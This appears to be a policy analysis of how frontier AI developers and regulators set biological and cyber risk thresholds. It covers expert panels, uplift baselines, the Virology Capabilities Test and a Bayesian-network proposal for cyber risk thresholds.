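Expert judgment has also become more important to the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version tied each capability level to a set of required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026 the company has instead recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, which means someone has to judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

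### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI says its threat models draw on information from its own teams and outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat models.

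In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI says in it that the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts on risks and safeguards. It also says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological and cyber misuse, as the panels in this field try to do. But the document includes no estimates and no method for producing them. It names no experts, describes no way of combining their views and reports no disagreement. The final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

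The older document counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer one includes any risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Although the financial threshold is hundreds of times lower, the newer document's top two biology tiers repeat the older one's High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

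This may not be a mistake, since a model that helps novices make biological weapons could well cause harm on either scale. But if OpenAI had based its thresholds on estimates of harm, a much lower bar should have led to a lower threshold, or at least to an explanation of why it didn't. The thresholds look more like descriptions of worrying abilities than the results of a calculation.

OpenAI has since announced, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to that threshold. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The timing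 of the rewrite looks bad because the rule was just beginning to constrain OpenAI, but the company had also learned a lot about such models by then. If OpenAI published who advised on the new wording and what they disagreed about, outsiders could better judge whether it changed the rule to avoid the constraint or because of what it had learned.

OpenAI has disclosed more about outside help in other areas. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported the company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with its staff, but did not say whether the council would advise on thresholds. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will work inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors will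 examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work, which is different from setting a biology or cyber threshold.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind comes closest to expressing its thresholds as a quantity that a panel could estimate. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber threshold has a similar form. Risk modellers already estimate expected harm, but the thresholds give no figure for it, and the framework does not describe the reference scenarios where it sets out the thresholds.

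Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. These may draw on expert assessments as well as test results. The company relies partly on "expert-driven estimates" of things it cannot measure when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. This is the clearest reference to elicited numbers in any of the four companies' frameworks, but the company doesn't explain who gives the estimates or how it combines them. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the latest changes but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

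According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company holds workshops with experts, including outsiders where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then designs tests for those scenarios, again with outside advice where relevant. It considers government officials essential for some risks because only they have the necessary knowledge. A model crosses the critical threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios. Meta's outline of the process does not specify the format of the workshops or a rule for settling disagreements.

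| | Role of outside experts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually comment on risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | May advise on risks and safeguards | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Help to analyse risk "as needed" | An internal governance body |
| Meta | Join workshops on scenarios where relevant | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

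The thresholds would be hard to compare even if every company published its experts' answers, because the companies measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with the models of 2023. If people complete a task 5 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with the AI of 2023 and 20 percent with a new model, the new model quadruples their success rate on OpenAI's baseline but only doubles it on a 2023 baseline. An expert asked whether the uplift is "meaningful" needs to know which baseline the company uses.

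The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, has published some advice on choosing scenarios. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting with the worst outcomes, partly by studying past attacks such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm. It also recommends that developers state their assumptions about attackers' tools, skills and resources. Past attacks give experts concrete cases to reason from, but they are a poor guide to attacks that nobody could carry out before AI.

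### Experts as authors and graders

Experts also influence thresholds by writing the tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes how 57 virologists helped the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety write and review the 322 multiple-choice questions in the Virology Capabilities Test.

To measure human performance, the builders gave each virologist only questions from that person's own specialty, because questions about other groups of viruses would have lowered the virologists' scores and made AI look better than it is. They also left out any questions the person had helped to write or review, since those would have given the virologist an unfair advantage. They then compared each AI model with each virologist on the same set of questions.

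The virologists averaged about 22 percent correct on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and outscored roughly 95 percent of the virologists.

Turning a human baseline into a threshold requires deciding which humans a model has to match, and this choice can matter more than anything in the test. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, beat 53 percent of the virologists, so it would have crossed a threshold set at the median expert. Of the models compared, only o3 would have crossed one set at the 95th percentile, about a year later. The survey that linked this test to epidemic risk used an even stricter standard, a top team of virologists.

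AI Frontiers argues that companies have set some thresholds so high that virologists who know enough to do serious harm would fall below them. This is a good objection to treating a score below the threshold as proof of safety. The article's writers helped to produce the test, so they have an interest in how companies use it, but the test's results support their argument. The average specialist scores 22 percent, so a low score can't show that someone is harmless.

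Their next step is weaker. They reason that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have these skills, that AI could give those skills to hundreds of millions, and that the chance of a deliberate release therefore grows by orders of magnitude. But the results of the Active Site trial suggest that access to a model that answers virologists' questions is not the same as having a virologist's skills. A baseline shows how a model compares with certain people on certain questions, but not what a particular attacker could do with the answers or how many people would try.

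Thresholds based on trials with people also depend on judgment. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had people work on planning tasks with and without the model, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant risk. The group without the model scored 25 percent, so a fivefold improvement would have meant a score of 125 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI complained that it was unclear where the threshold had come from. Anthropic measured an improvement of about 2.5 times, which it considered low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had reached its policy's threshold for helping novices.

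In an earlier exercise, published by the RAND Corporation in 2024, teams playing attackers wrote plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts then scored how viable each plan was, using a Delphi procedure to work through their differences. The difference in scores between the two groups was not statistically significant. The models are now far out of date and the study had few teams, so the result is weak evidence about present risk. The design is still useful because it makes the experts' judgments part of a documented procedure, unlike the developers' frameworks.

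### What regulators ask for

California and the European Union now require large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI, California's law requires a published framework for managing, assessing and reducing these risks, as well as reports on individual models. The law defines the harm numerically, but OpenAI's approach to compliance shows that companies have considerable freedom to choose their own tiers and methods.

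Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who follow it develop scenarios for each systemic risk, build risk models from those scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either numerically or qualitatively. The code includes expert interviews and panels among the possible sources of information, and it calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It doesn't prescribe a procedure such as IDEA or the Classical Model, so a company could satisfy it with a formal panel that publishes every answer, or with a few conversations and a verbal rating.

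OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary under the code. The company says it will consider at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating, and will update it if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. A change in expert opinion could justify an update, but OpenAI's examples are changes in the model or its use, and serious incidents.

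British guidance is older and less demanding. The UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encourages companies to assess risks thoroughly, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each threshold, and be ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set the goal of defining the point at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards, and invited companies, academics and civil society to contribute. Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has yet published an authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds. OpenAI cites the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, as an influence on its approach, alongside international standards.

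GovAI points out that the developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This gave lawmakers something workable to build on, but it also carried the frameworks' vagueness about how experts should turn evidence into a threshold into the rules.

### A proposal for probabilistic cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which express an unacceptable level of risk as a number, such as the probability of an outcome. All four companies mainly use capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, although Meta starts from outcomes. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to develop risk thresholds for cyberattacks.

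Jackson and colleagues first compared the cyber thresholds that companies had published. Several thresholds used similar ideas, such as automating attacks or helping less skilled attackers, but differed on whom the model had to help and how much. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying a threshold, and xAI relied on training its model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers conclude that company thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models, and that governments' thresholds are vague.

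They want thresholds to be clear, based on evidence and practical to apply. They also want them to be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that a developer can tell when a model is getting close. Their suggested tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones affect which. Each quantity has a table giving its probability for every combination of the quantities that point to it, known as its parents. The probability of any complete set of values is then

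P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | parents of *x*₂) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

A farmer worried about potato blight could use a network with just two quantities. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a wet spring, and blight strikes in 40 percent of wet springs and 10 percent of dry ones. The chance of blight is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

The farmer has decided to spray whenever the chance of blight exceeds 25 percent, so does not need to spray yet. Then a new forecast raises the chance of a wet spring to 60 percent. The chance of blight rises to 28 percent, which is above the threshold, although blight is no more likely than before in either a wet or a dry spring. The network can also update the chance of a cause from its effect. If the farmer had kept the first forecast and then learned only that blight had struck, the chance that the spring had been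 wet would have risen from 30 to 63 percent.

In a network for cyber risk, test scores, red-team results and reports of real attacks would inform different quantities, and the overall estimate would change as new evidence arrived. This would help because the field changes quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with little skill who used an AI agent against 17 organisations in a month in early 2025, and a state-sponsored campaign later that year in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A threshold written before the first case would have needed review by the time of the second.

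A network can also represent causes that affect several stages of an attack. If it treats an AI model's general ability as a cause of every stage, the stages' probabilities rise and fall together. Many simpler risk models wrongly treat the stages as independent.

A yes-or-no quantity with three yes-or-no parents needs a table of eight probabilities, one with five parents needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Where there are no data, experts have to supply these numbers. The Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism model is an example of the problems that can arise when analysts ask experts for thousands of them. The National Research Council's objection that attackers adapt could also apply here.

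Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing. They look at how AI affects factors such as the realism and volume of phishing messages, and how it helps defenders. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it is common enough for many of the quantities to be measured. For the same reason, success with phishing would be only limited evidence that the approach works for rare catastrophes, where experts would have to supply most of the numbers.

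The proposal does not set a definite threshold, and a government or company would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate. But critics could examine that decision separately from the estimates.

### Openness and secrecy

Publishing a threat scenario lets outsiders find missing steps, unrealistic attackers and bad estimates. An attacker may also learn from it which route experts consider most promising, or which obstacle a model could remove.

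Anthropic has the most detailed public policy on redactions. It may redact a risk report for public safety, legal, commercial or privacy reasons, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. In a full external review, reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them hides something important to a disagreement. This is a good compromise because readers learn from someone independent whether the missing parts matter, but the policy rarely requires such a review.

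Meta will redact its reports to protect trade secrets or where the law allows, and will give its reasons unless that would create undue risk. Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not reduced. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, so it works with national security officials on how to assess them. Almost no outsider will be able to check the scenarios used in those assessments, so the public has to trust the officials.

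Researchers who run panels can limit what participants write down, as the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did for pathogens. But this removes the exchange of reasons that seems to make discussion useful.

Developers could safely publish much of what their frameworks leave out. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of experts a company consulted, their fields, the rule for combining their answers or how far apart those answers were. The Forecasting Research Institute published most of this for its biology survey, and SaferAI did so for its cyber panel. Companies may have good reasons to withhold experts' names, because named advisers could face pressure from the company's critics or attention from hostile governments.
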